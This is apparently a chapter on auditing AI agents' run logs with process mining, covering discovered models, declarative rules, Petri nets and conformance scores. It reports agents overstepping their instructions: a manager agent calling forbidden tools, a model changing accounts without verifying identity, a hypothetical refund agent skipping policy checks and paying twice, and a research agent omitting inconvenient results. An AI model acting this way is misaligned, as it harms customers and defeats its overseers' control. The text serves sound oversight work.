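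The finished model allows V and L in either order, then optionally P, then either D or any number of Rs, and then N. All 100 runs fit it. It rules out LPRN because V is compulsory. A model built this way can always run to completion, which is one reason the method is popular.

A common variant of the inductive miner ignores rare arrows, but this filtering can't correct every kind of noise. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) describes an irrelevant event that falls between two related ones. If the refund agent sometimes writes a status message between L and P, the filter can delete the arrows to and from the message, but it doesn't restore the direct arrow from L to P that they replaced. The auditor has to remove such events before mining.

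### Fitness and precision

The inductive model fits every run partly because it is permissive. It would also accept a refusal without a policy check, which never happened, or fifty refunds in a row. Fitness doesn't measure this permissiveness, so we also need precision, which falls as the model allows more behaviour that was never recorded.

One common way to calculate precision is to make two counts for each event in the log. The first is how many different activities ever follow the same preceding sequence in the log, and the second is how many the model allows at that point. Precision is the sum of the first counts divided by the sum of the second. After the sequence VL, for example, the log continues with P or R, while the inductive model also allows D. Over the 494 events of the refund log, the sums are 836 and 968, so precision is 0.86.

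| Model of the refund log | Runs that fit completely | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| V, L, P, then R or D, then N | 80 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The inductive miner's model | 100 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Any activity at any time | 100 of 100 | 0.28 |

Process miners call the last of these a flower model because, in its diagram, every activity loops out from a central point like a petal. It has perfect fitness for any log with the same activity names, and an auditor can learn nothing from it about the order of activities.

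The middle model offers the best balance for describing the log, but it would be a bad standard for judging it. Its policy check is optional only because the agent skipped the check ten times. If the auditor compared the log with this model, those ten runs and the four double refunds would all conform. Deleting the odd runs before mining would give the strict model in the first row, but the auditor would then be deciding which behaviour is right and hiding that decision in a data-cleaning step. Because a discovered model can only describe what the agent did, whoever is responsible for the task has to approve the behaviour.

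### Twelve collections of agent runs

The most extensive test of discovery on agent logs so far is *Automata from Agent Traces*, by Cho and colleagues at Holistic AI and University College London. They used twelve public datasets, each with 184 to 8,337 runs and 6 to 42 activity names. The agents repaired software, browsed websites, operated desktops and phones, or served customers.

The standard miners mostly produced loose models. The heuristics miner reached fitness of 0.95 or more, but its precision averaged 0.45. The inductive miner had almost perfect fitness and an average precision of 0.25. Across the ten datasets for which the paper lists figures, the average precisions are slightly lower, at 0.42 and 0.24 respectively. The alpha algorithm failed on every dataset, with fitness between 0.05 and 0.63. The heuristics miner achieved the best precision, 0.80, on a telecom support dataset.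 That model has only 13 steps although the dataset has 42 activities, so it probably uses coarser activity names than the rest of the study.

Cho and colleagues propose a simpler model, a finite automaton, which consists of states and labelled transitions between them. They build a tree of every opening sequence of activities in the log, then merge all the points that the agent reached by the same activity. Finally, they delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. The result is close to a directly-follows graph without the arrows that occurred only once.

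The automata had between 7 and 43 states. The construction always gives one state per activity plus a starting state, so the refund log, with six activities, would get seven. The number of states therefore depends on how many activities a log contains, not on how orderly the agents are. Better evidence of regularity is that the automata could replay runs held back from the construction with a fitness of at least 0.997, where fitness is the share of a trace that an automaton can follow before reaching a step it doesn't allow.

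The automata were not flower models either, since they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real sequences in the datasets tested. These percentages are not comparable with the miners' precision, which the researchers calculated differently. Shuffling a long trace also creates so many unusual pairs of adjacent steps that nearly any sensible model would reject it.

Smaller changes are a harder test, and a more relevant one. The team altered one step at a time in runs from seven datasets and counted how often the automaton noticed:

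| Change to a run | Rejected, lowest and highest dataset |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 93% to 100% |
| Insert a step | 90% to 100% |
| Replace a step with another | 77% to 100% |
| Delete a step | 61% to 98% |

Deleted steps were the hardest to detect, which matters to an auditor because a skipped check is a deleted step. In the refund log, deleting V from VLPRN is hard to detect because every arrow in the remaining trace, LPRN, exists. Deleting the last step is never detected, because the automaton accepts any beginning of an acceptable run. An agent that refunds the customer without then sending a notification would therefore score a perfect 1.

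The researchers also tested whether the automaton could distinguish failed runs from successful ones. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

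Fitness alone scored about 0.50, so it was useless for this purpose. The researchers had built each automaton from failed runs as well as successful ones, so the automata already included the paths that led to failure. As a result, nearly every run fitted almost perfectly, and nearly every comparison was a tie. An auditor who mines a company's whole log and then scores the same runs for fitness will have the same problem.

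Other features of the automaton did much better, including how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were there, how many errors occurred, and how surprising each step was. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of visits to the current state that continued with that step. In the refund log, 80 of the 84 refunds led to a notification and four to another refund. Ignoring a small correction for rare events, the notification has a surprise of 0.07 bits and the second refund 4.4 bits. Such a score would highlight the double refunds that fitness does not detect.

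Using all these features, a classifier predicted failure with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 on eight datasets of real runs. The automaton's features explain only part of this performance. In a slightly different test on the telecom data, which gave the 0.94, a neural network reached 0.96 using simple statistics such as how often each activity occurred, and the same kind of network reached 0.97 using the automaton's features instead. In most of the datasets, "failure" means that the agent did not complete its task. Only ATBench labels runs as safe or unsafe, and the classifier scored 0.89 on it. A classifier also needs labelled runs, which the auditor of a new deployment may not have.

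An alternative is to mine the successful and failed runs separately and compare the results. For a software repair agent, the automaton of the successful runs had 9 states and 16 transitions, while that of the failed runs had 25 states and 60 transitions. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because more than 80% of the runs had failed and a larger sample will include more of the rare transitions. All 16 of the states found only in failed runs came from unusual tool outputs. For the customer service agents, successful and failed runs produced the same diagram and differed only in how often the agents made each transition.

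Dorsch and colleagues found a difference of this second kind in their query-writing agent. They asked it 69 questions ten times each and divided the 690 runs by whether the agent judged that it had succeeded. It went straight from a search to a database query, without first looking at how the data were organised, 14% of the time in unsuccessful runs and 9% of the time in successful ones. Harder questions could account for both the hasty queries and the failures. The researchers then added instructions about which steps should follow which, and the overall share of hasty queries fell from 10% to 5%. Answers to the simplest questions improved, but answers to the most complex ones got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to a more rigid procedure.

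### The manager that did the calculating

Discovery is most useful when it reveals behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Fournier and colleagues found two examples in their calculator, a program of three agents using the same language model. One agent broke formulas into steps, one calculated with tools for addition, subtraction and so on, and a manager assigned the work. The manager's instructions required it to delegate and not call tools itself.

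The team ran the program 290 times on a single formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. They named each activity after both the agent and the tool, as in "manager, addition". The resulting diagram showed that the manager had used the mathematical tools itself in most of the runs. If the activities had been named after the tool alone, the calculation would have looked normal. The diagram also contained calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, though the formula has none. According to the logs, the language model had added them.

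The first fix was a setting that gave the manager an empty list of tools, but the manager still called some tools. The team then rewrote the task description and the manager's role to forbid tool use more strictly, and in the new runs only the calculator agent called tools. Without the second round of mining, the developers might well have assumed that the setting had worked.

Fournier and colleagues wanted to separate variation that the developer had asked for from unintended variation. At one branching point, either the calculator agent or the manager agent did the addition after a division. The researchers used a language model to check whether the program's instructions called for this split. Its output cited the instruction that addition follows division, which explains the order of the operations but not why a different agent took over. According to the output, the instruction does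 not mention the agents but still fits the split. The researchers treated the unexplained change of agent as a gap for the developer to close.

### How many runs are enough

A path missing from the diagram may simply be too rare to have occurred yet. If a branch has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fournier and colleagues require this to be below 5%, which means

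*n* > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| True frequency of the branch | Runs needed to see it at least once, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Their 290 runs were slightly fewer than the number required to detect a branch that agents take in 1% of runs. With the 100 runs in the refund log, the auditor would miss such a branch 37% of the time.

Only runs that reach a branching point count toward the number needed to find its rare branches. In the calculator, 122 of the 290 runs reached the split between the two agents. The team needed 176 more runs to reach it, which would have taken about 418 more runs overall, and they decided not to do the extra runs for a toy example. The refund agent declines about one request in five, so finding a 1% branch that follows a refusal would take roughly 1,500 runs.

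Observing a branch once also doesn't show how common it is. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *E* at 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*². The refund agent skipped the recorded policy check in 10 of 80 refunds, or 12.5%, with a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 169 refunds in total.

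Seeing the whole diagram takes more runs than finding a single branch. Cho and colleagues show that (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ) runs are enough to see all *r* arrows with probability 1 − δ, provided each arrow appears in at least a share *p* of runs. For a software repair agent whose diagram has 51 arrows, with a minimum share of 1% and δ = 0.05, about 693 runs are enough.

All these formulas assume that the sample resembles the work the auditor cares about. The 290 identical calculations show how much the program varied on one formula, but not how much it would vary on formulas with real parentheses. If the refund agent misbehaves only when a customer threatens legal action, ten thousand requests without such threats won't reveal it.

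### Partial orders

The miners described so far treat each trace as a fixed sequence, even when the sequence of steps doesn't matter. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order and checks the policy at the same time, and the order system always responds first. Every trace then has L before P, so a miner will draw an arrow from L to P that looks like a requirement. An auditor who adopted it as a rule would wrongly report a violation if the order system ever ran slowly enough for P to come first.

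A partial order avoids this by recording only the precedences known to hold. Formally, it is a relation ≺ in which no event precedes itself, and *a* ≺ *b* and *b* ≺ *c* imply *a* ≺ *c*. Two events may be left unordered. *Revealing Inherent Concurrency in Event Data* (2025) defines POWL, a modelling language that builds workflows from single steps, choices, loops and partial orders. In a POWL model, V and L could both precede P with no order between them.

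*Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (Kourani, Breuer et al., 2026) adapts the inductive miner to accept partially ordered traces. The method draws an arrow from one step to another when the first immediately precedes the second, and a pair of opposite arrows when the two are unordered. The miner already treats opposite arrows as a sign that two steps are parallel, so the rest of its procedure barely changes. The alternative, writing out every sequence that a trace allows, would distort the counts, because *k* unordered events have *k*! possible sequences and a single run with four parallel calls would become 24 traces.

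This works if the log shows which events were unordered, for instance through overlapping start and end times, but many agent logs contain only a sequence. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, estimate the hidden partial order from many successful runs of the same task. Their method assumes that at each step the agent picks from the actions whose prerequisites are complete, with a small allowance for errors in the log. It then looks for the partial orders that make the recorded runs most plausible.

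They tested it on six tasks in which agents set up cloud computing services, each with 5 to 12 steps, and compared the results with dependencies that cloud architects had specified. Their method had an F1 score of 0.95, and the heuristics miner had 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of proposed dependencies that are correct and the share of correct dependencies that the method finds. The inductive miner again produced models that fitted every run but also allowed too many other sequences of steps.

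The score of 0.95 depends on favourable data, because it comes from a test in which every unordered pair of steps had appeared in both orders. The method can recognise two steps as unordered only if they appear in both orders, so if an agent always does things in the same order, the method can't tell which parts of that order matter. In a related set of tests, F1 was 0.87 when 90% of the unordered pairs had appeared both ways, and only 0.41 when 80% had. The researchers controlled this percentage by generating some of the runs from the correct answer, whereas an auditor has to use the log as it is.

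The contents of the calls can also show which calls depend on others. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) counts one call as dependent on another only if the first uses a value that could have come only from the second. In artificial travel-booking dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies, this rule found 94.3% of the dependencies, and 92.8% of the links it proposed were correct, for an F1 of about 0.94. A measure based on how often one call directly followed another had an F1 of 0.71.

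El Yadouni and Li also use the arguments to distinguish retries from repeated work. Several calls whose arguments change slightly until one succeeds are probably retries, while calls that each concern a different item are separate tasks. For the refund agent, two payment calls for the same order and amount after a timeout would look like a retry, but calls for two different orders would not. Their system merges retries into the last call. This helps it turn past runs into reusable programs, but would hide a possible double payment from an auditor.

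Data dependencies can still miss the sequence of steps that matters most in an audit. The refund agent's payment function needs an order number and an amount, which both come from the order lookup. It uses nothing from the identity check or the policy check, so the data dependencies would allow the agent to pay first and do both checks afterwards. The shop intends the checks to come first, but somebody has to write that rule down.

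## Writing down the intended workflow

The shop probably has most of the material for a standard already, in its refund policy, a manual for human staff and the agent's instructions. But these texts leave gaps for readers to fill, and software can't fill them. The auditor has to decide, for example, whether the agent must verify the customer before looking up the order or only before paying the refund.

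### Who sets the standard

At the shop, the manager in charge of refunds should approve the standard, as physicians did for the Aachen flowchart. The agent's developers can explain what each tool does, but if they alone approved the standard, they would be approving the rules used to judge their own work. The manager should approve it before seeing how many runs break each rule, because a rule that half the runs break is tempting to drop.

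*Modeling clinical activities based on multi-perspective declarative process mining with openEHR's characteristic* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes a suitable mix of people for this work: three medical specialists, three informatics experts and a database engineer. They wrote five rules for stroke care and checked the records of 358 patients at a Chinese hospital against them. Two of the rules required patients to have a brain scan and a blood glucose test before the clot-dissolving drug rt-PA, and to receive the drug within 60 minutes of arrival. Of the 281 patients who received it, one had no scan, 17 had no glucose test and 69 waited more than 60 minutes.

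Even this team's published rules seem to contain an error. The coded blood pressure limit refers to a fever drug where the text refers to the clot-dissolving drug. The reported results cover all 281 patients, so the software probably used the right rule, but somebody should always compare the coded rules with the written ones.

Xu and colleagues also warn against treating a guideline's recommendations as "must-do" actions, because experts write guidelines with ideal patients in mind. The approver should therefore mark each rule as mandatory or advisory. At the shop, the policy check would be mandatory and an instruction to keep messages short would be advisory.

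People also tend to remember a rule only when they see it broken. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025), an expert at the Dutch employee insurance agency described how the agency handles claims, and a language model turned the description into 18 rules. An algorithm then used those rules and 144,046 past claims to discover a workflow. When the expert reviewed it, it allowed several things the expert knew to be wrong, such as a claimant repaying the same money twice. This review led to six more rules, and a second review led to one more. The shop's auditor could show the manager the graph of what the agent does and ask which arrows should not be there.

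### Flow models and Petri nets

A flow model sets out the paths a run may take and rules out all others. The classic notation is the Petri net, which consists of places, transitions and arrows between them. Each transition stands for an activity, and tokens in the places mark how far the run has got. A transition can fire, meaning its activity may happen, only when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition has an arrow to.

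The shop's procedure needs six transitions:

| Activity | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| V (verify customer) | Start | Verified |
| L (look up order) | Verified | Order found |
| P (check policy) | Order found | Policy checked |
| R (issue refund) | Policy checked | Decided |
| D (decline refund) | Policy checked | Decided |
| N (notify customer) | Decided | End |

A run conforms if its activities can fire in the recorded order, starting with a single token in "start" and finishing with a single token in "end". VLPRN conforms. In VLRN, the token is still in "order found" when the refund comes, so R cannot fire. In VLPRRN, the first refund has already moved the token to "decided", so the second cannot fire. R and D take their token from the same place, so a conforming run can include either but not both.

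This net also rejects the six LVPRN runs. If the manager allows the agent to look up the order first, the auditor can start the net with two tokens, one for V and one for L, and require both activities before P. The stricter net accepts 80 of the 100 runs, and the looser one accepts 86.

### Declarative rules

Declarative rules require or forbid certain relations between steps and allow everything else. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, therefore call rule-based specifications "open", in contrast to "closed" flow models, which allow only what they list.

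The best-known language for such rules is DECLARE. Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, in *DECLARE*, presented it as a prototype system for loosely structured processes, and it drew partly on research into clinical guidelines. DECLARE supplies rule templates, and the auditor fills in the activities. For example, the template Precedence(*a*, *b*) means that *b* may occur only after *a*.

Each template has an exact meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which evaluates a formula at a given position in a trace. The formula R is true at a position if the activity there is a refund. Besides the ordinary signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the logic has signs for time:

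- ○φ: there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- ◇φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- □φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ W ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or to the end of the trace if ψ never does.

A trace satisfies a rule if the formula is true at its first step. Three rules for the refund agent are:

| Rule in words | DECLARE | Formula | Runs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
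| No refund before a policy check | Precedence(P, R) | ¬R W P | 10 (VLRN) |
| At most one refund | AtMostOne(R) | ¬◇(R ∧ ○◇R) | 4 (VLPRRN) |
| A notice after every decision | Response(R, N) and Response(D, N) | □((R ∨ D) → ◇N) | 0 |

Because R includes payments that timed out, the second rule also finds possible double payments.

The third rule shows why the logic assumes finite traces. If a trace never ended, a missing notice could always appear later, but once a run has finished, it is clear whether the rule was met. Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL framework can also check runs in progress, but it leaves rules of this kind until the run is over.

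Some rules can't be written with activity names alone. One of the stroke rules requires two different nurses to check each dispensed drug, so the software has to compare the names in two fields. AgentLTL can apply a rule separately to each value that appears in a run. For the customer who returned items from two orders, the auditor could write ∀*x*: ¬R(*x*) W P(*x*), which means that no order *x* may receive a refund before a policy check on that order. The refund on order 4412 would break this rule even though the agent had checked order 4411.

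### Which form to use

The three rules accept all six LVPRN runs because none of them concerns the order of V and L. They would also accept LPRN, which lacks verification, and VL, in which the agent stops without deciding. Both Petri nets reject those traces. The auditor can add Precedence(V, R) and a rule that every run must contain a decision, but has to think of them first.

An audit based on a flow model raises false alarms if the model omits an acceptable path, whereas an audit based on a set of rules misses violations if the set omits a rule.

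Flow models suit fixed procedures, where listing every acceptable path is feasible. Van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg (2009), in *Declarative workflows*, observe that classical workflow systems, which follow such models, support work well when it is structured and needs little flexibility. Flow models have difficulty covering everything that is allowed in looser work, according to Di Ciccio and Montali. Rules are therefore the better choice for a coding or research agent. The shop could use a net for the steps from policy check to notice and a few rules for the conversation around them.

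### Getting rules out of ordinary language

Language models can draft the formulas, but they make mistakes that are hard to see. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and had each model translate each one five times. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement and defining the basic events badly.

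One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. Many of the wrong ones reversed an implication. A typical formula permitted the override when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did.

The same mistake would invalidate the audit of the refund agent. Suppose a model translates "refund only after a policy check" as □(P → ◇R), meaning every policy check must be followed by a refund. The ten VLRN runs would then pass because they contain no policy check, and the 20 runs in which the agent correctly declined a request would count as violations.

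Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model the list of events in advance, though they did not test this. An auditor who already has an action vocabulary can easily supply this list.

DECLARE templates may be easier for models than free formulas. Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 31 rules as ordinary sentences, in three wordings each, and asked seven models to recover them. The two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, found 98% of the rules when they worked on one sentence at a time with examples. But only about three quarters of the rules they produced were correct, so a reviewer would have had to remove the rest.

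The models also differed in how they handled vague sentences. Twelve test sentences lacked information that a rule needs, such as which of three blocking steps the writer meant. In nearly all of them, o3 either asked a relevant question or declined to write a rule, while two weaker models regularly wrote rules anyway. Given the insurance expert's description, o3 flagged a step that did not exist in the log. It also asked what to do about "one to three payments", which the available templates could not represent, and the expert settled for "at least one".

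In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making agents' plans safe. In one benchmark they cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Newer models will probably do better than those tested, but someone still has to check what they write.

The manager can do this without reading formulas. The auditor can show the manager short example runs, such as LVPRN, LPRN and VLPDN, ask which are acceptable, and then test whether the formulas accept the same ones. The examples should include runs that no agent has yet produced, because a faulty rule may still classify every run in the log correctly.

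### AgentPex and rules from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that takes its rules from the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give it) and the descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model writes rules on how the agent may respond, the order of its steps, which tool calls may not follow one another, and which values each tool accepts. It may include only rules that the text states explicitly. For an airline's customer service agent, this produced 68 rules on responses and 36 on the order of steps. AgentPex then uses further language model calls to compare each run with the rules, which costs about two cents a run.

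The test covered 424 runs by three models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The models completed similar shares of their tasks, between 37.5% and 41.4%, but broke different rules. OpenAI's o4-mini scored best on the order of steps, but it was the only one that changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message 449 times, which was also against the rules.

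In a small check on the telecom runs, nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt and one had lost a condition. This suggests that the rules were mostly faithful, but with so few checked, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. A lost condition can create many false violations. For example, if the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500 and the extracted rule leaves out the amount, every small refund without approval is wrongly flagged as a violation.

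Human reviewers also confirmed all 13 violations they examined. But they looked at only two "compliant" verdicts, so the check provides almost no evidence of how many violations AgentPex misses.

AgentPex bases part of its standard on a language model's prediction of the steps each task should take, as well as on explicit rules, and it penalises departures from the predicted plan. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but did not fetch the bookings again to confirm. Confirming may well be good practice, but no human had approved the predicted plan, so an auditor should ask the airline about such a departure.

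A system prompt is also an incomplete source. If the shop's developers left the policy check out of it, AgentPex would have no explicit rule about the check, so the auditor should extract rules from the refund policy too. A prompt also doesn't always make clear which instructions are orders and which are advice. The agents had instructions to use a calculator tool, but in 11 instances Claude did the arithmetic itself. *Willful Disobedience* raises the question of whether such an instruction is binding, which only the people responsible for the agent can answer.

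### COVENANT and compiled workflows

*COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) turns written instructions into a flow model. Its software splits the text at headings, numbered steps and paragraphs, and a language model picks out the actions and conditions in each piece. Ordinary code then arranges these into a tree and converts the tree into a graph, with a node for each action and a fork for each condition. During a run, a controller shows the agent only the current step and moves on when the result passes its checks. COVENANT is meant to control agents, but an auditor could compare finished runs with the same kind of graph.

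Wang and colleagues tested it on 120 cases from three benchmarks, with 25 combinations of language model and agent software. The success rate rose from 43.2% to 73.1%. The share of runs that failed because the agent departed from the workflow fell from 51.0% to 22.6%, according to a language model that judged the failures. Some of the improvement may come from code the team wrote for each benchmark, such as routines that tidy up the agent's arguments.

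Results for the airline cases got worse by four percentage points. One task required the agent to cancel every single-passenger booking, but the workflow did not explicitly show a step being repeated for several bookings, and agents often stopped after one. Results for this task got worse in 24 of the 25 combinations. An auditor using the same graph might well have accepted the runs that stopped too early.

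Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the compiled workflows misrepresented the instructions. An automatic check accepted all 120 graphs and rejected 600 deliberately damaged ones, but it tests only whether a graph is well formed. They also proved that converting the tree into a graph neither adds nor removes paths. There is no such proof for the step from text to tree, which the language model performs.

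Their further proof, that the graph contains no forbidden path, assumes that the tree contains none. The proof still holds if the tree leaves out permitted paths. Excluding forbidden paths is a sensible priority for a controller, since a missing permitted path only makes the agent less flexible. But an auditor using the same graph would wrongly report every run that took the missing path as a violation.

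### Agents without a written procedure

A general coding or research agent usually has no manual that an auditor could turn into a workflow, and two good solutions to the same problem may share few steps. The auditor can still write rules for a few actions that matter however the agent solves the problem. Rules for a coding agent might forbid it to delete files outside its project or read stored passwords, and require it to run the tests before merging code.

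Elkoussy and Perez take this approach with the agent that answers questions about program code. They require only that it search before answering, that it read a file, and that every name, file path and number in the answer appear in the result of some tool call. If *a* is the answer, ent(*a*) the set of such items in it, and out(τ) the set of items in the tool results of run τ, the last rule is

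∀*e* ∈ ent(*a*): *e* ∈ out(τ).

A similar rule could require a research agent to retrieve each paper before citing it. This would catch invented references, but not cases where the agent misunderstood a real paper.

An auditor can also compare new runs with earlier ones that a person has approved. For their main benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez derive rules from a reference run, including which tools the agent must call, in what order and how often. Their reference runs are reliable because a program produced them by following a known procedure. A company's past runs may not have followed the right procedure, so somebody has to read each one before it becomes a reference. The patient-advocacy study showed that a good result is not enough to approve a run. The auditor also needs several approved runs of the same kind of task, because rules derived from a single run would turn every accidental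 detail into a requirement.

Records of how people did the work are a less promising source, partly because they often don't show what people had permission to do. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, mined eight years of records from an open-source project to write specifications for new agents. They sorted the contributors into eight roles, but six of these had only one kind of recorded activity, so the mined rules were informative only for the other two. The records also covered large steps, such as submitting a change, while a coding agent's log contains every edit and test. Ten students and researchers read specifications for four of the roles and gave them a median rating of 2 out of 5 for making clear when the agent may act without approval.

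One objection to checking a few rules is that it leaves most of the agent's behaviour unaudited. Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues state the principle behind such rules in *Constraint-Based Workflow Models*: "everything that does not violate constraints is allowed". That includes harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. Even in the simple refund log, 200 of the 494 events are verifications and order lookups, which none of the three rules mentions. The share of events outside the rules would be far larger for a coding agent.

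Defenders of the approach can reply that a stricter standard would be worse. Nearly every run of an open-ended task would deviate from a flow model, and nobody would read thousands of reports of harmless deviations. Serious harm also tends to require particular actions, such as paying, deleting, publishing or sending data elsewhere, and a rule about one of these actions applies regardless of the steps that led to it.

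This works well for harm that involves a recognisable action, but less well for a research agent that leaves out inconvenient results, because each of its steps may look normal. The auditor can partly make up for this by listing the activities that no rule covers and reading a random sample of runs in full. The sample sizes for finding rare branches apply here too, but the auditor still has to recognise a problem that no rule describes.

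## Measuring how far runs depart from the intended workflow

The strict Petri net of the shop's procedure accepts 80 of the 100 refund runs. For the other 20, the auditor wants to know what went wrong and how badly. Process mining software can score each run, but token replay, alignment and rule-based scoring rank different runs as the worst.

### Token replay

Token replay takes a trace through the Petri net one event at a time. If an activity can't fire because a place has no token, the software inserts one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end, it counts the leftover tokens as remaining. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, give the usual score for a trace:

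fitness = ½ (1 − *m*/*c*) + ½ (1 − *r*/*p*),

where *p*, *c*, *m* and *r* are the numbers of produced, consumed, missing and remaining tokens. For VLRN, the run with no recorded policy check, the running totals are:

| Step | What happens | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The software puts a token in "start" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V | The token moves to "verified" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
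| L | The token moves to "order found" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R | "Policy checked" is empty, so the software inserts a token | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| N | The inserted token moves on to "end" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Finish | The software removes the token from "end" | 5 | 5 | 1 |

One token remains in "order found" because the agent never made the policy check, which would have consumed it. With five tokens produced, five consumed, one missing and one remaining, the fitness is 0.80. The tokens also show that the fault is at the policy check, the only step that connects "order found", where a token remained, to "policy checked", where one was missing. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes this use of missing and remaining tokens to find local violations.

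An inserted token can hide later faults. Suppose the agent refunds a customer without checking the policy and sends a notice, then checks the policy, refunds again and sends another notice. The trace is VLRNPRN. The software inserts one token for the first refund. The token left in "order found" then lets the late check, the second refund and the second notice fire without any more insertions. The run's fitness is 0.875, higher than the 0.80 for VLRN, although the agent made the same mistake and also paid twice.

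Berti and van der Aalst call this problem token flooding. When a run differs greatly from the model, the inserted tokens make steps available that should have stayed unavailable, and the score comes out too high. Their improved version of token replay tries to identify the superfluous tokens.

### Alignment

Alignment compares the whole trace with whole paths through the model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes it as a walk through the trace and the model together, using three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, both take the same step. In a log move, only the trace advances, because the agent did something the model doesn't allow at that point. In a model move, only the model advances, because it requires a step the agent did not take. Synchronous moves carry no penalty, and the software searches for the sequence of moves that reaches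 the end of both with the lowest total penalty.

For VLRN, the cheapest alignment has a single model move, for the missing policy check. LVPRN, in which the agent looked up the order before verifying the customer, needs two moves:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | L | V | – | P | R | N |
| Model | – | V | L | P | R | N |

The early lookup is a log move, and the lookup that the model places after verification is a model move. An equally good alignment keeps L in place and moves V instead. *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes that a trace can have many alignments, and when several are equally good, the software may report any of them. Six runs like this could therefore appear in a table of results as six misplaced lookups or six misplaced verifications.

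If every log move and model move costs 1, the fitness of a trace is

fitness = 1 − cost / (length of the trace + length of the shortest path through the model).

The denominator is the number of unmatched steps there would be if nothing in the run matched the model. VLRN has four steps and the shortest path through the shop's model has five, so VLRN scores 1 − 1/(4 + 5) = 0.889.

| Variant | Runs | Token replay fitness | Alignment cost | Alignment fitness |
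|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLPRN and VLPDN | 80 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| VLRN (no policy check) | 10 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.889 |
| LVPRN (lookup before verification) | 6 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.800 |
| VLPRRN (two refund calls) | 4 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Mean of all runs | 100 | 0.964 | 0.26 | 0.973 |

Some software adds up the tokens of the whole log before calculating token replay fitness, so longer traces count for more. This method gives 0.966 here. The difference is small, but an auditor comparing two months should use the same method for both.

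### High averages and misleading rankings

The agent paid ten of its 80 refunds without a recorded policy check. Its runs still have a mean fitness of 0.973, and a manager who reads that figure will probably conclude that nearly everything is in order. If the agent had skipped the check before all 80 refunds and made no other mistake, the mean would still have been 0.911.

The average is high partly because most runs are correct and partly because one missing step lowers a run's score only slightly, especially in long tasks. If the correct path had 50 steps, a run that left out one crucial check would still score 0.990.

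*Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) reports the share of traces that fit perfectly alongside the overall fitness. For the shop, this share is 80%. The manager can see from this that one run in five departed from the procedure, but can't distinguish the runs that matter from the six in which the agent looked up the order early.

The ranking of individual runs is also wrong. Alignment gives its lowest score to LVPRN, where the agent verified the customer late but before checking the policy or paying anything. It gives the best score of the three to VLPRRN, where the agent may have paid twice. A step in the wrong place takes two moves to correct, while an extra payment takes only one. The extra payment also lengthens the trace, which increases the denominator and raises the score.

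A low score is just as hard to interpret without knowing how much each departure was penalized. The Aachen hospital scored between 0.66 and 0.69, but Benevento and colleagues used the software's default settings, so the scores did not reflect how serious each departure was for a patient.

### Costs set by severity

Alignment does not require every move to cost the same. As Schwanen and van der Aalst point out, removing one activity from a trace may be harmless while removing another changes whether the process was correct at all. The shop's manager could choose costs like these:

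| Departure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Missing verification or policy check | 10 |
| Extra refund | 10 |
| Missing notice to the customer | 5 |
| Any other missing or extra step | 1 |

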